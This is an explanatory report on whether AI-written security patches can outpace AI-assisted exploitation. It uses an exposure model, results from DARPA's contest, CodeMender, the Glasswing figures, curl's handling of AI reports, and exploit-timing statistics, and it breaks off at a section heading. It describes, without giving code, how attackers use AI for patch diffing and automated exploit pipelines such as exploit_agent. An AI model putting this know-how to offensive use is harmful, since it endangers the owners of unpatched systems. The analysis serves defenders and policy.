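# Can AI patching outpace AI-accelerated exploitation in practice?

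## What would it mean for patching to outpace exploitation?

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an attacker make the software do something it should not, such as reveal a stored password or run the attacker's own program. An exploit is working code, or sometimes just a procedure, that uses the mistake. A patch is a change to the software that removes the mistake. The software's maker releases the patch, usually in an update, and then somebody has to deploy it, which means installing it on every machine that runs the software. The exploit still works on any machine that doesn't have the patch.

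AI systems now do much of the skilled work in both attack and defense. They find vulnerabilities, write patches and write exploits faster than people did. Whether this leaves defenders ahead depends partly on what "ahead" means.

Most of the data on this comes from public lists. The CVE Program gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a CVE ID so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. For example, CVE-2010-4344 is a memory error in the mail server Exim. Software makers, open-source projects and research groups can issue these identifiers if the programme authorises them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) explains that the issuer typically reserves an identifier when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, and publishes the record later, usually with a fix. A CVE is evidence that a flaw is public, but not that anyone has used it in an attack.

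The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, tracks flaws that attackers have used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three criteria for listing a flaw: it has a CVE ID, reliable evidence shows that attackers have used it, and owners have a clear action to take, such as installing an update. Attempted attacks count, even against a honeypot (a decoy machine that defenders put online to attract attackers). A proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates how a flaw could be exploited, does not count. A KEV entry therefore means that someone tried to exploit the flaw, but not necessarily that they succeeded. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a larger list of the same kind.

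### The defender's steps and the attacker's

A researcher might find a flaw in a library that reads image files and tell the maker privately. Somebody then has to confirm that the flaw is real, normally by reproducing it. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of automated vulnerability detection, describes this stage as constructing a reproducible exploit. Next, a developer writes a fix and checks that it removes the flaw without breaking anything else. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) describes the remaining steps for the Firefox browser: other developers review the patch, its author adds it to the public code, and the team merges it into the release branches. Users get the update only after that, and the announcement follows.

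The maker develops a patch once for everybody, but it has to be installed on each machine separately. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a Georgetown University policy brief, Lohn and Jackson (2022) point out that the delay in writing a patch is the same for every potential victim, while the delay in distributing it can differ. Some machines update promptly, but some organisations hold off because they cannot tolerate the downtime or fear that a buggy patch will break something they depend on.

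An attacker can find the flaw independently, which takes much the same work as the researcher's. Or the attacker can wait for the patch and compare the software before and after it, because the changed code points to the flaw. This second method, called patch diffing, skips the work of discovery but cannot begin until a patch ships. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, includes this trade-off. Either way, the attacker still has to build a working exploit, then find a target that runs the vulnerable version and that the exploit can reach.

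Patch diffing is older than today's AI systems. *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam et al., 2008) showed that software could generate exploits for five Microsoft programs from the patches that Windows Update delivered. Schneier (2008), in *Reverse-Engineering Exploits from Patches*, relayed the concern that an attacker could wait for a patch, turn it into an exploit, and put that in a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) before most owners knew the patch existed.

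For defenders, AI can speed up most of the steps that consist of reading and writing code. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) lists finding classes of bugs, generating reproducible test cases, producing candidate patches and prioritizing known weaknesses. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes agents that locate a fault, write a fix and run the tests in a single loop. Review is harder to speed up because a maintainer has to decide whether to trust the change. Many large vendors also release updates on a fixed schedule, as Microsoft does with its monthly security updates. AI helps least with installation. It could help an owner test an update, but a hospital would still have to wait until a scanner was not in use to restart it.

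AI can speed up an attacker's discovery of flaws, patch diffing and exploit writing. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents compiled versions of a program from before and after a patch, with no source code or description of the flaw. The agents recovered the flaw in most cases, and the stronger ones sometimes built a working exploit, though in a laboratory and with the models' safeguards off. Delivery barely needs AI, and Lohn and Jackson leave it out of their calculations because they judge that malicious code already spreads too fast to add meaningful delay. Attackers therefore have no obvious counterpart to patch installation, a slow step that depends on many other people.

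### A simple model of exposure

Count days from any fixed starting point. Let *E* be the day on which attackers have a working exploit, *R* the day on which the maker releases the patch, and *D* the deployment lag on one particular machine. The owner installs the patch on day *R* + *D*, so

exposure = *R* + *D* − *E*,

or zero if that comes out negative. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, uses nearly the same expression (remediation time minus exploit development time, with a floor at zero) and represents AI help for attackers by dividing the development time by a speed-up factor.

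It also matters whether *E* depends on *R*. For a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before a patch exists, it does not. The attackers found the flaw on their own, so each day the maker saves in producing the patch shortens exposure by a day.

An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public and patched but still open on machines without the patch. Suppose attackers build their exploit from the patch itself and need *x* days to do it. Then *E* = *R* + *x*, and

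exposure = *R* + *D* − (*R* + *x*) = *D* − *x*.

*R* cancels out. If the maker releases the patch a month sooner, attackers also start a month sooner, and the machine stays open to attack for just as long.

The numbers below are invented, and round, to show the arithmetic.

| Case | Inputs, in days | Exposure, in days |
|---|---|---|
| N-day, slow owner, slower attacker | *D* = 40, *x* = 5 | 35 |
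| N-day, slow owner, faster attacker | *D* = 40, *x* = 0.5 | 39.5 |
| N-day, prompt owner, faster attacker | *D* = 2, *x* = 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Zero-day, slow patch | *E* = 0, *R* = 30, *D* = 40 | 70 |
| Zero-day, fast patch | *E* = 0, *R* = 1, *D* = 40 | 41 |

In the n-day rows, an attacker who works ten times faster adds only 4.5 days of exposure for the slow owner, who was already exposed for 35. Cutting that owner's lag from 40 days to 2 would then remove 38 days. Faster exploit writing makes more difference to prompt owners, because it exposes people who used to patch in time. With *D* = 2, exposure was zero at *x* = 5, because installation beat the exploit by three days, but it is a day and a half at *x* = 0.5.

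For the zero-day, writing the patch in one day instead of 30 saves 29 days. That is a worthwhile gain, but 41 days remain, 40 of them deployment lag. *R* also includes any time before the maker learns of the flaw. If attackers secretly use it for 25 days, writing the patch faster wouldn't shorten that period, though finding the flaw sooner would.

One flaw can be both cases at once, because *E* is a different day for different attackers. A spy agency may have an exploit on day 0, while criminals get theirs on day *R* + *x* by reading the patch. If a defender finds and fixes a flaw before attackers would have found it, a zero-day with 70 days of exposure becomes an n-day with at most 39.5. If no attacker would ever have found it, the patch creates up to 39.5 days of exposure where there would have been none. Much of the argument over AI-driven discovery depends on which of these outcomes is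 more common.

*R* also cancels only if attackers first see the fix when the user's own supplier releases it, and sometimes they see it much earlier. Android phones run a version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) describes how a fix passes from the public Linux code through Google's own branches and the vendors' firmware builds before a phone's owner can install it. If the fix becomes public on day *U*, then *E* = *U* + *x* and the exposure is (*R* − *U*) + *D* − *x*. Using invented numbers again, if the phone maker releases the fix 60 days after it becomes public, *D* = 10 and *x* = 0.5, the exposure is 69.5 days. In this case, the phone maker can shorten the exposure by passing on the existing patch faster.

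Owners can also end exposure without a patch. CISA uses "workaround" to mean a manual change that protects a vulnerable system until the maker's patch arrives. It also tells federal agencies to take a product off their networks if they cannot update it.

A more serious simplification is the assumption that *R* and *D* don't change with the number of flaws found. Faghani treats repair as a queue. Once usable findings arrive faster than staff can handle them, the backlog grows, and overloaded staff get worse at picking out the dangerous flaws, which then wait behind minor ones. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses different mathematics to derive a related condition: attacker activity has to grow more slowly than both discovery and patching. Speeding up patching alone can therefore leave discovery as the weak point. Both results are theoretical, and show how a defender could work faster and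 still fall behind, but not that any defender has.

Lohn and Jackson did this calculation with probabilities instead of single numbers of days. They fitted curves to historical delays and calculated the chance that a machine lacks the patch while an exploit exists. Removing the patch-writing delay lowered the peak share of exposed machines by about 13 percent, and making adoption five times faster lowered it by about 25 percent. They estimated that if patches and exploits could both be written instantly, 30 percent more systems would be exposed after a hundred days than with neither advance. The percentages are dated because the delays come from human work before 2022. The model's structure is less dated, but in the technical companion to the brief, Lohn and Jackson (2022) assume that the delays at each stage are independent, which means that attackers do not wait for the patch. Where attackers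 do wait, *D* − *x* implies that even 13 percent overstates the benefit of writing patches faster.

### Three claims inside "AI patching wins"

The claim that AI patching is winning may mean that AI writes patches faster than attackers write exploits. Researchers could test this in a laboratory by timing AI systems on both jobs for a set of real flaws. A patch would count only if it removed the flaw and left the software working, and an exploit only if it succeeded against a realistic target. Testing the claim outside the laboratory requires the dates when software makers received reports and released fixes, and public records of these dates are sparse. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, searched open, machine-readable sources for 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found no date on which any of them was reported to its maker. Writing the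 patch first also doesn't ensure that computers are protected. When attackers work from the patch, the patch comes first by definition, but the machine in the table is still open to attack for 39.5 days.

A stronger claim is that owners install patches before attackers use the exploits. In the model, this means zero exposure on most machines, or at least on the ones that matter. Testing it requires the dates of the first attack and of installation for the same flaw across many machines, and both are hard to get. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that most public exploitation dates record the day a catalogue listed the flaw, which can be years after the attacks began. Each organisation holds its own installation dates, which are not public, and Mosk, who measures how fast makers fix flaws, cautions that a maker's fix does not show whether or when users installed it. Update records from customers'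 machines would help, as would repeated internet scans that identify which version each server runs, compared with the first attacks recorded by honeypots. The data would have to show the whole spread of machines, not only an average, because even if 95 machines in 100 update within a day, attackers can find enough targets among the other five.

Most people presumably care instead about whether successful attacks fall over time. Measuring this requires yearly counts of break-ins through software flaws, from sources whose ability to detect them has not changed much. The KEV catalogue can't provide these counts because it counts flaws rather than victims and includes failed attempts. The percentage of flaws exploited can also mislead. If attackers exploit 10 of 1,000 disclosed flaws one year and 10 of 2,000 the next, the share halves but the number stays the same. Mosk estimates the two separately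 for this reason. Crediting patching with a fall in break-ins would also require a comparison group, since attackers may have switched to stolen passwords.

Break-ins could well rise even if owners install patches before attackers exploit the flaws they fix, because attackers have moved to zero-days. Break-ins could also fall while machines sit unpatched for weeks, if attackers can exploit only a few of the flaws open to them and pick the most profitable.

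## Can AI write correct security fixes, and do maintainers release them?

AI can bring forward the release day (*R* in the exposure model) only if its patches are correct and someone is willing to release them. For open-source software, that person is a maintainer, who reviews and releases changes to a project, often as a volunteer.

### The DARPA contest

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025 and gives a baseline for patch writing. In the final, seven teams' systems had about 143 hours to find and patch flaws without human help. They worked on real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws, mostly modelled on old ones. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

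According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems analysed 54 million lines of code, found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average of 45 minutes per patch. Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* reported this as 77 percent found and 61 percent patched, because the organisers first believed they had planted 70 flaws. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raises the figures to 86 and 68 percent. The corrected release mistakenly describes the 68 percent as a share of the flaws identified; that share is 80 percent (43 of 54).

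The contest's best-known cost figure, about $152, is the cost per successful task, according to Carney's slides. It isn't the price of a patch, because a task could also be an input that proves a flaw exists, a verdict on a bug report, or a bundle linking these together. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 patched flaws. That overstates the price of a patch because it includes all the searching and a lot of duplicated work.

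The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 6 in projects written in C and 12 in Java. They patched 11, all in Java. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of the contest based on its full database, reports 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. On either count, the systems patched a smaller share of the real flaws they found (61 or 48 percent) than of the planted ones (80 percent), though the numbers are small.

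All seven systems wrote patches in roughly the same loop. A system usually started with an input that crashed the program and the crash report. A language model looked for the cause and wrote a change. The system then rebuilt the program and ran the crashing input again. If the program still crashed, the model tried again with the failure as feedback. Six systems also ran the project's own tests. Three used a language model to judge the patch, and two spent a few minutes fuzzing the patched program, feeding it large numbers of altered inputs to see if any still crashed it. The organisers then tested each patch against every crashing input that any team had found for that flaw.

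Many of the failures were ordinary engineering problems. The systems in second and third place stopped working partway through, and a bug in one team's submission software ruined its patch score. The winning system allowed 30 minutes per flaw, and building Wireshark, a large network analysis program, took most of that time. Other failures came from the difficulty of patching itself. No team produced a valid patch for seven Java flaws, mostly infinite loops, because a program that hangs leaves little trace of where the mistake is. Zhang and colleagues put patch accuracy at 84 percent for the winner and 23 percent for the least accurate team, whose bad submissions came in bursts on one or two projects.

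### CodeMender

Google DeepMind's CodeMender does similar work on live projects. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, describe an agent built on Google's Gemini models that works in these steps:

1. It looks for the root cause with a debugger, a code browser, and program analysis, both static (examining the code without running it) and dynamic (watching it run). In one case the crash report showed a write past the end of a block of memory, but the actual mistake was elsewhere, in how the program kept track of nested XML elements.
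2. It writes a change that addresses that cause. The change in the XML case was only a few lines long.
3. It tests the change. Besides fuzzing, it uses differential testing, which compares how two versions of a program behave on the same inputs. A separate critic model compares the old and new code and looks for anything that used to work and no longer does. If a check fails, the agent revises the patch.
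4. A human researcher reviews the patch before it goes to the project.

By October 2025, after six months, projects had accepted 72 of CodeMender's fixes. Popa and Flynn do not say how many fixes projects turned down, so we cannot calculate an acceptance rate to compare with the contest. They also used CodeMender to harden code before anyone had found a flaw in it. In parts of libwebp, an image library, it added annotations that make the compiler insert memory checks. Popa and Flynn say that with these checks, attackers could not have exploited the libwebp flaw they used against iPhones in 2023.

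In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, a free service that has fuzzed open-source projects since 2016 and reported tens of thousands of bugs. Kilian and Ingram (2026) explain in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz now passes the crash details and surrounding code to CodeMender, and attaches the resulting patch to the report when one is available. The integration launched as a beta that covered only memory safety flaws in C and C++. The DARPA finalists had patched none of the real flaws they found in those languages. Google engineers review each patch during the beta, and Google sends none to projects that ban AI-written code. Kilian and Ingram say Google is cautious because many maintainers have received AI patches that took more effort to review than they were worth.

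### Why a patch can pass every test and still be wrong

A correct patch has to block every input that reaches the flaw and leave the program's other behaviour unchanged. Tests can check only part of each requirement. Inputs other than the known crashing one may also reach the flaw, and the project's tests cover only the behaviour its developers thought to check, which might not include what the patch changed.

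Zhang and colleagues measured how often human reviewers reject AI-written fixes that pass automated checks. They gave the contest's planted flaws, each with a crashing input and crash report, to two simpler agents, one of them the general-purpose coding tool Claude Code. Claude Code produced 53 fixes that built properly, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests, but two reviewers rejected 20 of them. The reviewers also rejected 26 of the other agent's 57 such fixes.

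Some rejected patches capped how many times a loop could run without fixing the reason it never ended. In Mongoose, a networking library, the agents patched the files the crash report pointed to and missed the combined copy of the code that the compiler was using. A patch to an image library stopped the crash but got the colours at the edges wrong. Another patch created a memory leak by removing a line that freed memory.

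Both agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model far behind current ones, so the rejection rates are probably higher than today's systems would get. A better model will write fewer bad patches, but the same tests will still miss the bad ones it does write. The finalists' systems, which mostly checked patches more thoroughly, usually had lower error rates than the two simple agents. Generating all the patches cost only about $341 in model fees, but the last check, reviewing them by hand, took two person-weeks.

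An incomplete fix is also risky to release, because patch diffing can lead attackers to a flaw that is still partly open. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, which much software uses to transfer data over the internet. His *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) reports that whenever the project announces fixes, researchers immediately run them through AI models to find omissions and similar mistakes nearby. Attackers could use AI models in the same way.

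### Project Glasswing and the dispute over its numbers

Human review also limits how many flaws can be handled after they are found. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which uses its Claude models, including Mythos Preview, to find flaws in important software. When Anthropic first began reporting flaws found by AI, its own researchers checked each one and wrote the patches by hand. That became impractical as the numbers grew, and outside security firms now check many of the findings.

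Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of totals for open-source software, along with a ledger that has an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Many entries are only a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, until the project has had time to fix the flaw. These were the dashboard's totals on 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates, before any human check | 37,966 |
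| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by the project | 629 |

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity used the ledger and reached a harsher result. He counted 7,349 findings made public out of 37,966, and only 217 marked fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and marked just 15 more as fixed. The ledger also had 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Garrity called this a "staggering failure".

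Dividing 217 fixes by 37,966 candidates understates the share of findings that get fixed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Some candidates are wrong, and maintainers haven't seen most of them.

The 217 is almost certainly too low as well. VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice as many. Software makers usually publish a CVE along with the patch, although a CVE isn't exactly a fix and one finding can have two. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already reported in September that the dashboard listed 421 patched findings and the ledger 202. Over the next two months the dashboard's figure rose by 208 and the ledger's by 15, so the evidence that fixes have stalled depends on the ledger being up to date. Anthropic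 updates the ledger in occasional batches, which may partly explain the difference. Both figures cover only the open-source flaws that Anthropic disclosed, so they exclude what its partner companies fix in their own products.

Even on Anthropic's figures, projects had patched only 12 percent of the findings reported to them. That is up from 6 percent in May, when Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted 97 patched out of 1,596. Many of the November reports were only weeks old, but more than 4,000 reported findings still had no known patch.

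Garrity was also suspicious that the share of findings confirmed as real had risen to 94.2 percent while duplicates piled up. Duplicates don't lower the share, because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The share is a fair measure of whether Claude can recognise a bug, but a poor guide to how much useful work reaches a maintainer. Severity ratings have a similar problem. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of the findings that both it and the maintainers had assessed as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent.

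Findings are also delayed before they reach maintainers. By November, the security firms had confirmed over 4,000 more findings than Anthropic had reported through them, and Anthropic attributes much of the delay to limited capacity. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published in October, Anthropic wrote that it had more than 29,000 candidate findings and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. In response, it launched OSS Scanner, which sends the model's reports to projects that ask for them, without human review. In the terms of *OSS Scanner*, Anthropic recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

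VulnCheck objects that sending unverified reports shifts the work of checking them onto maintainers. The objection has some merit, even though these maintainers volunteer for the work. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) noted that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. The dashboard's November figure for direct reports is only 3,225, because Anthropic had since found that many reports duplicated its other findings and stopped counting them.

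### What curl did with 45 reports

Curl joined OSS Scanner at the end of October 2026 and received 45 vulnerability reports in a single email on 5 November. In VulnCheck's early tally of 34 of them, the maintainers had judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low severity and not yet decided on the other 9.

Most of the rejected reports still described real bugs. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) classifies all 45 reports as five low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, three that were not bugs, and one that was completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 described a real problem, though only 11 percent were vulnerabilities. Curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowers that percentage. The bugs tended to be ones that no user had ever run into.

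Several reports included suggested patches. A few of the patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The completely wrong report suggested a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. This is recent evidence from a single project, but it suggests that maintainers can't yet release AI patches without reading them.

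Thirteen days after the email, curl had only 11 of the reported bugs left to handle. But OSS Scanner is only one of curl's sources of reports, and Stenberg describes all the key maintainers as strained and overloaded. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that AI reports are now typically accurate, though much too wordy, and that ignoring real flaws because an AI found them would leave users vulnerable. The main complaint used to be false reports, which a project could close without fixing anything.

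Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders can help judge and fix them. More serious flaws stay private. Attackers can also read the public reports, and Stenberg accepts that this gives them slightly more time to exploit the flaws before a fix ships. Curl is a well-run project, but it chose this extra exposure for its users because it did not have enough people to do the work privately.

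In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The credits can pay for a model to draft patches, but they don't directly solve curl's shortage of people who know the code well enough to approve those patches.

### Paying others to do the maintenance

Red Hat, a software company owned by IBM, has tried to get past the bottleneck by paying engineers to do the work. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reported in October that the project had remediated more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries since June 2026. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to it.

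Many businesses run an old version of a library and don't want to upgrade, so a fix in the newest version doesn't help them much. Under Lightwell's premium service, a customer reports a flaw in the exact version it uses. Red Hat assesses the flaw and writes a backport, a fix adapted to that version. It coordinates with the open-source project to make sure the fix is technically acceptable, then builds the corrected package on its own machines and signs it so the customer can verify where it came from. The customer then only has to install the package.

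The volunteers no longer have to write and release a fix for every old version, but coordination still takes some of their time. The total of 400 comes from Red Hat, and Poireault does not report how many of the fixes the projects have released themselves. Until a project releases a fix, anyone who isn't a Lightwell customer is still running the flawed version.

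## How fast do attackers exploit flaws, and how much has AI sped them up?

The exposure model needs *E*, the day a working exploit first exists. Only the attackers know that date, so security firms use the first attack they can find and measure how long before or after the patch or disclosure it came. Their results range from 7 days before to 80 days after.

### Mandiant's minus seven days

The most quoted series comes from Mandiant, a Google firm that investigates break-ins for its clients, and tracks the mean number of days between a patch's release and the first known exploitation of the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the mean was 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation came before the patch. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the latest figure to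 mean that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

A mean doesn't quite justify the word "routinely". It covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited, and a few zero-days exploited long before their patches can pull it below zero. Suppose attackers exploited ten flaws in a year, starting 42 days before the patch for three of them and 8 days after it for the other seven. The mean is −7 days, but owners had a week to install the patch for seven of the ten flaws.

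These invented numbers also show why a falling mean is hard to interpret. If attackers cut their time on the seven patched flaws from 8 days to 1, the mean would fall to −11.9 days. It would fall further, to −13, if attackers got no faster but investigators learned that the three zero-day attacks had begun 20 days earlier than previously thought.

The series also dates only the first known attack on each flaw. The three flaws that Mandiant most often saw exploited in 2025 were all zero-days, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw, which was in SharePoint, before the July patch, and three more did so after it. The flaw counts as a zero-day because of the earlier attacks, but prompt patching might have stopped the three later groups.

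AI can explain little of the long decline in the mean time to exploit, which fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025. The drop had already reached 64 days by 2024, before AI agents could write many exploits on their own. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

Subtracting the −7 from the time an owner takes to patch does not reliably give the owner's exposure. If a survey such as Verizon's put the median time to install a patch at 40 days, the subtraction would give 47 days. In the invented set, an owner who took 40 days would be exposed for 82 days to each of the three zero-days and for 32 days to each of the other flaws. The average is 47, but no flaw has that exposure. For an owner who patches in 2 days, the subtraction gives 9 days, but the actual exposure is 44 days to each zero-day and none to the rest. With real data,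 a survey's median can also include many flaws that nobody exploited, and owners may patch the exploited ones sooner.

### Why other firms get 3, 5 or 80 days

The security firm Rapid7 (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's KEV catalogue. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025. Zero-days can't lower this median far below zero, because CISA lists only flaws that have a CVE ID. But the median depends on how quickly CISA confirms attacks as well as how quickly they happen. The number of newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of at least 7 out of 10 and confirmed exploitation also rose in 2025, from 71 to 146.

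*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Rapid7's figures for the third quarter of 2026, which show an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation. The sample was 43 high-severity flaws, and attackers could exploit 34 of them without logging in or tricking a user into doing anything. The three-day average and the earlier five-day figure don't establish a trend, because the five-day figure is a median and ends with a KEV listing rather than exploitation.

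VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 80 days from CVE publication to exploitation in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. VulnCheck's medians are so much longer because it includes flaws of any age, and attackers often turn to old ones. Its breakdown of newly exploited flaws is more informative than the median:

| Time from CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
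|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1–31 days | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32–365 days | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The share exploited within a month of publication, including the zero-days, hardly changed, going from 38 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026. The median fell largely because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old.

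The second row is more worrying because in six months VulnCheck counted 75 flaws that attackers first exploited between 1 and 31 days after publication, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025. Faster attacks on published flaws would produce roughly this pattern. But the numbers are small, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that the first public evidence of an attack can appear long after the attack.

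### Exploits written with AI

None of these series separates attacks that used AI from attacks that didn't. Direct evidence comes from individual cases, most of them described by Google's threat researchers.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that the group believes an attacker developed with AI. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for administering systems over the web. The exploit let someone who had a valid password bypass two-factor authentication. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

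Google has "high confidence" that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, mainly because of how the exploit script looked. It had long explanatory comments, detailed help menus, a textbook layout and a made-up severity score. This style is good evidence that AI helped write the exploit, but weaker evidence that it helped find the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and asked a model for the script. The type of flaw is slightly better evidence that AI helped find it. The developer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust. Fuzzers tend to miss such errors because they don't cause crashes, while language models are fairly good at noticing them.

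The same document describes attackers using AI on flaws that were already public. APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check proof-of-concept exploits. Google judged that this gave the group more exploits than it could practically have managed without AI.

In November, Google described a system it calls exploit_agent, which turns software patches into attacks by itself. Google's researchers found it on an attacker's exposed server. Several AI agents compare the code of widely used web software before and after each patch, infer which flaw the patch removed, and draft an exploit, which the system then launches (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*; Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The server also held data from victims,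 many of them apparently French media, entertainment and education websites. Google has not named a group. It calls the attackers Russian-speaking because of comments in the code.

Two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous pipeline used against real targets. A person still had to set up exploit_agent, and one of the Russian comments is an instruction on where to put the access keys for the AI models. After that, according to Google, nobody had to approve or guide individual attacks.

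The useful number for the exposure model would be *x*, the time from patch to working exploit. Neither Otto nor Riley gives this time or a success rate for exploit_agent. The nearest figures in Riley's account concern two flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, which attackers exploited together as zero-days in late August 2026. Security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day of disclosure. Four days after disclosure, the monitoring firm GreyNoise tracked a campaign that probably used AI-built exploits and went on to hit hundreds of organisations. An owner who took a week to patch would have been too late for both the researchers' exploits and the campaign. But people also wrote exploits within days before they had AI, and the PaperCut case doesn't show how long these exploits would have taken without it.

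Many AI-written exploits don't work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most did not work and that AI had probably generated them. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, about 40 percent more per month than in 2025. They find that AI-written fakes are now common on code-sharing sites for well-known flaws, and they usually reject an entry because it contains no exploit code. Counts of published exploits therefore overstate attackers' productivity.

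A working exploit can spread quickly once it is public. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that 88 percent of attacks using a public proof of concept began within 48 hours of its publication.

Rapid7 is sceptical that AI has changed much so far. Only 8 percent of the threat reports it tracked in the third quarter of 2026 described an operational role for AI, and in the documented cases people still chose the targets. Christiaan Beek, who runs the firm's intelligence team, said that AI-driven discovery of flaws had exploded but that the matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized".

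The 8 percent figure probably underestimates how often attackers use AI, because a finished exploit may show no trace of the model that helped write it. The May script's style revealed that AI was involved, and exploit_agent was discovered because its operator left the server open. More careful attackers could have used the same methods unnoticed. However, Google says that AI systems running without supervision currently leave conspicuous traces, so their widespread use would be hard to miss.

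### When a rumour is enough

Attackers may not need to see a patch to work out an exploit. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an August report by Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language. Madhavapeddy knew only roughly what an undisclosed flaw was about, but that was enough for his own AI agents to find the exploit. He could have been using it well before the public patch.

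Open-source projects often handle serious flaws under an embargo, in which a small group learns about the flaw early and keeps it secret until the patch is ready. This works only if any hints that get out are too vague for attackers to use. Software developer Simon Willison commented that finding flaws at this speed appears incompatible with how embargoes now work and that projects will need a new process.

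A leak adds to exposure just as a fix does when it is public before Android phones receive it. If the rumour spreads ten days before the release and *x* is half a day, attackers have nine and a half days before any owner can patch. The Google Threat Intelligence Group would count an attack in that period as a zero-day, even though the maker already knew about the flaw.

This is one report from an expert who knew how to direct the agents, and it doesn't establish how often a rumour would be enough. But it makes Stenberg's decision to discuss curl's minor flaws in public look riskier, since a public bug report gives attackers far more information than a rumour. Madhavapeddy's suggestions, as one of Schneier's readers summarises them, include developing fixes in private, shipping updates continuously, and filtering out attacks at the network level while owners wait for a patch. Developing fixes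 in private would prevent the leak, and shipping updates continuously would shorten the wait between leak and release.

### Disclosed flaws doubled, and exploited flaws rose by less

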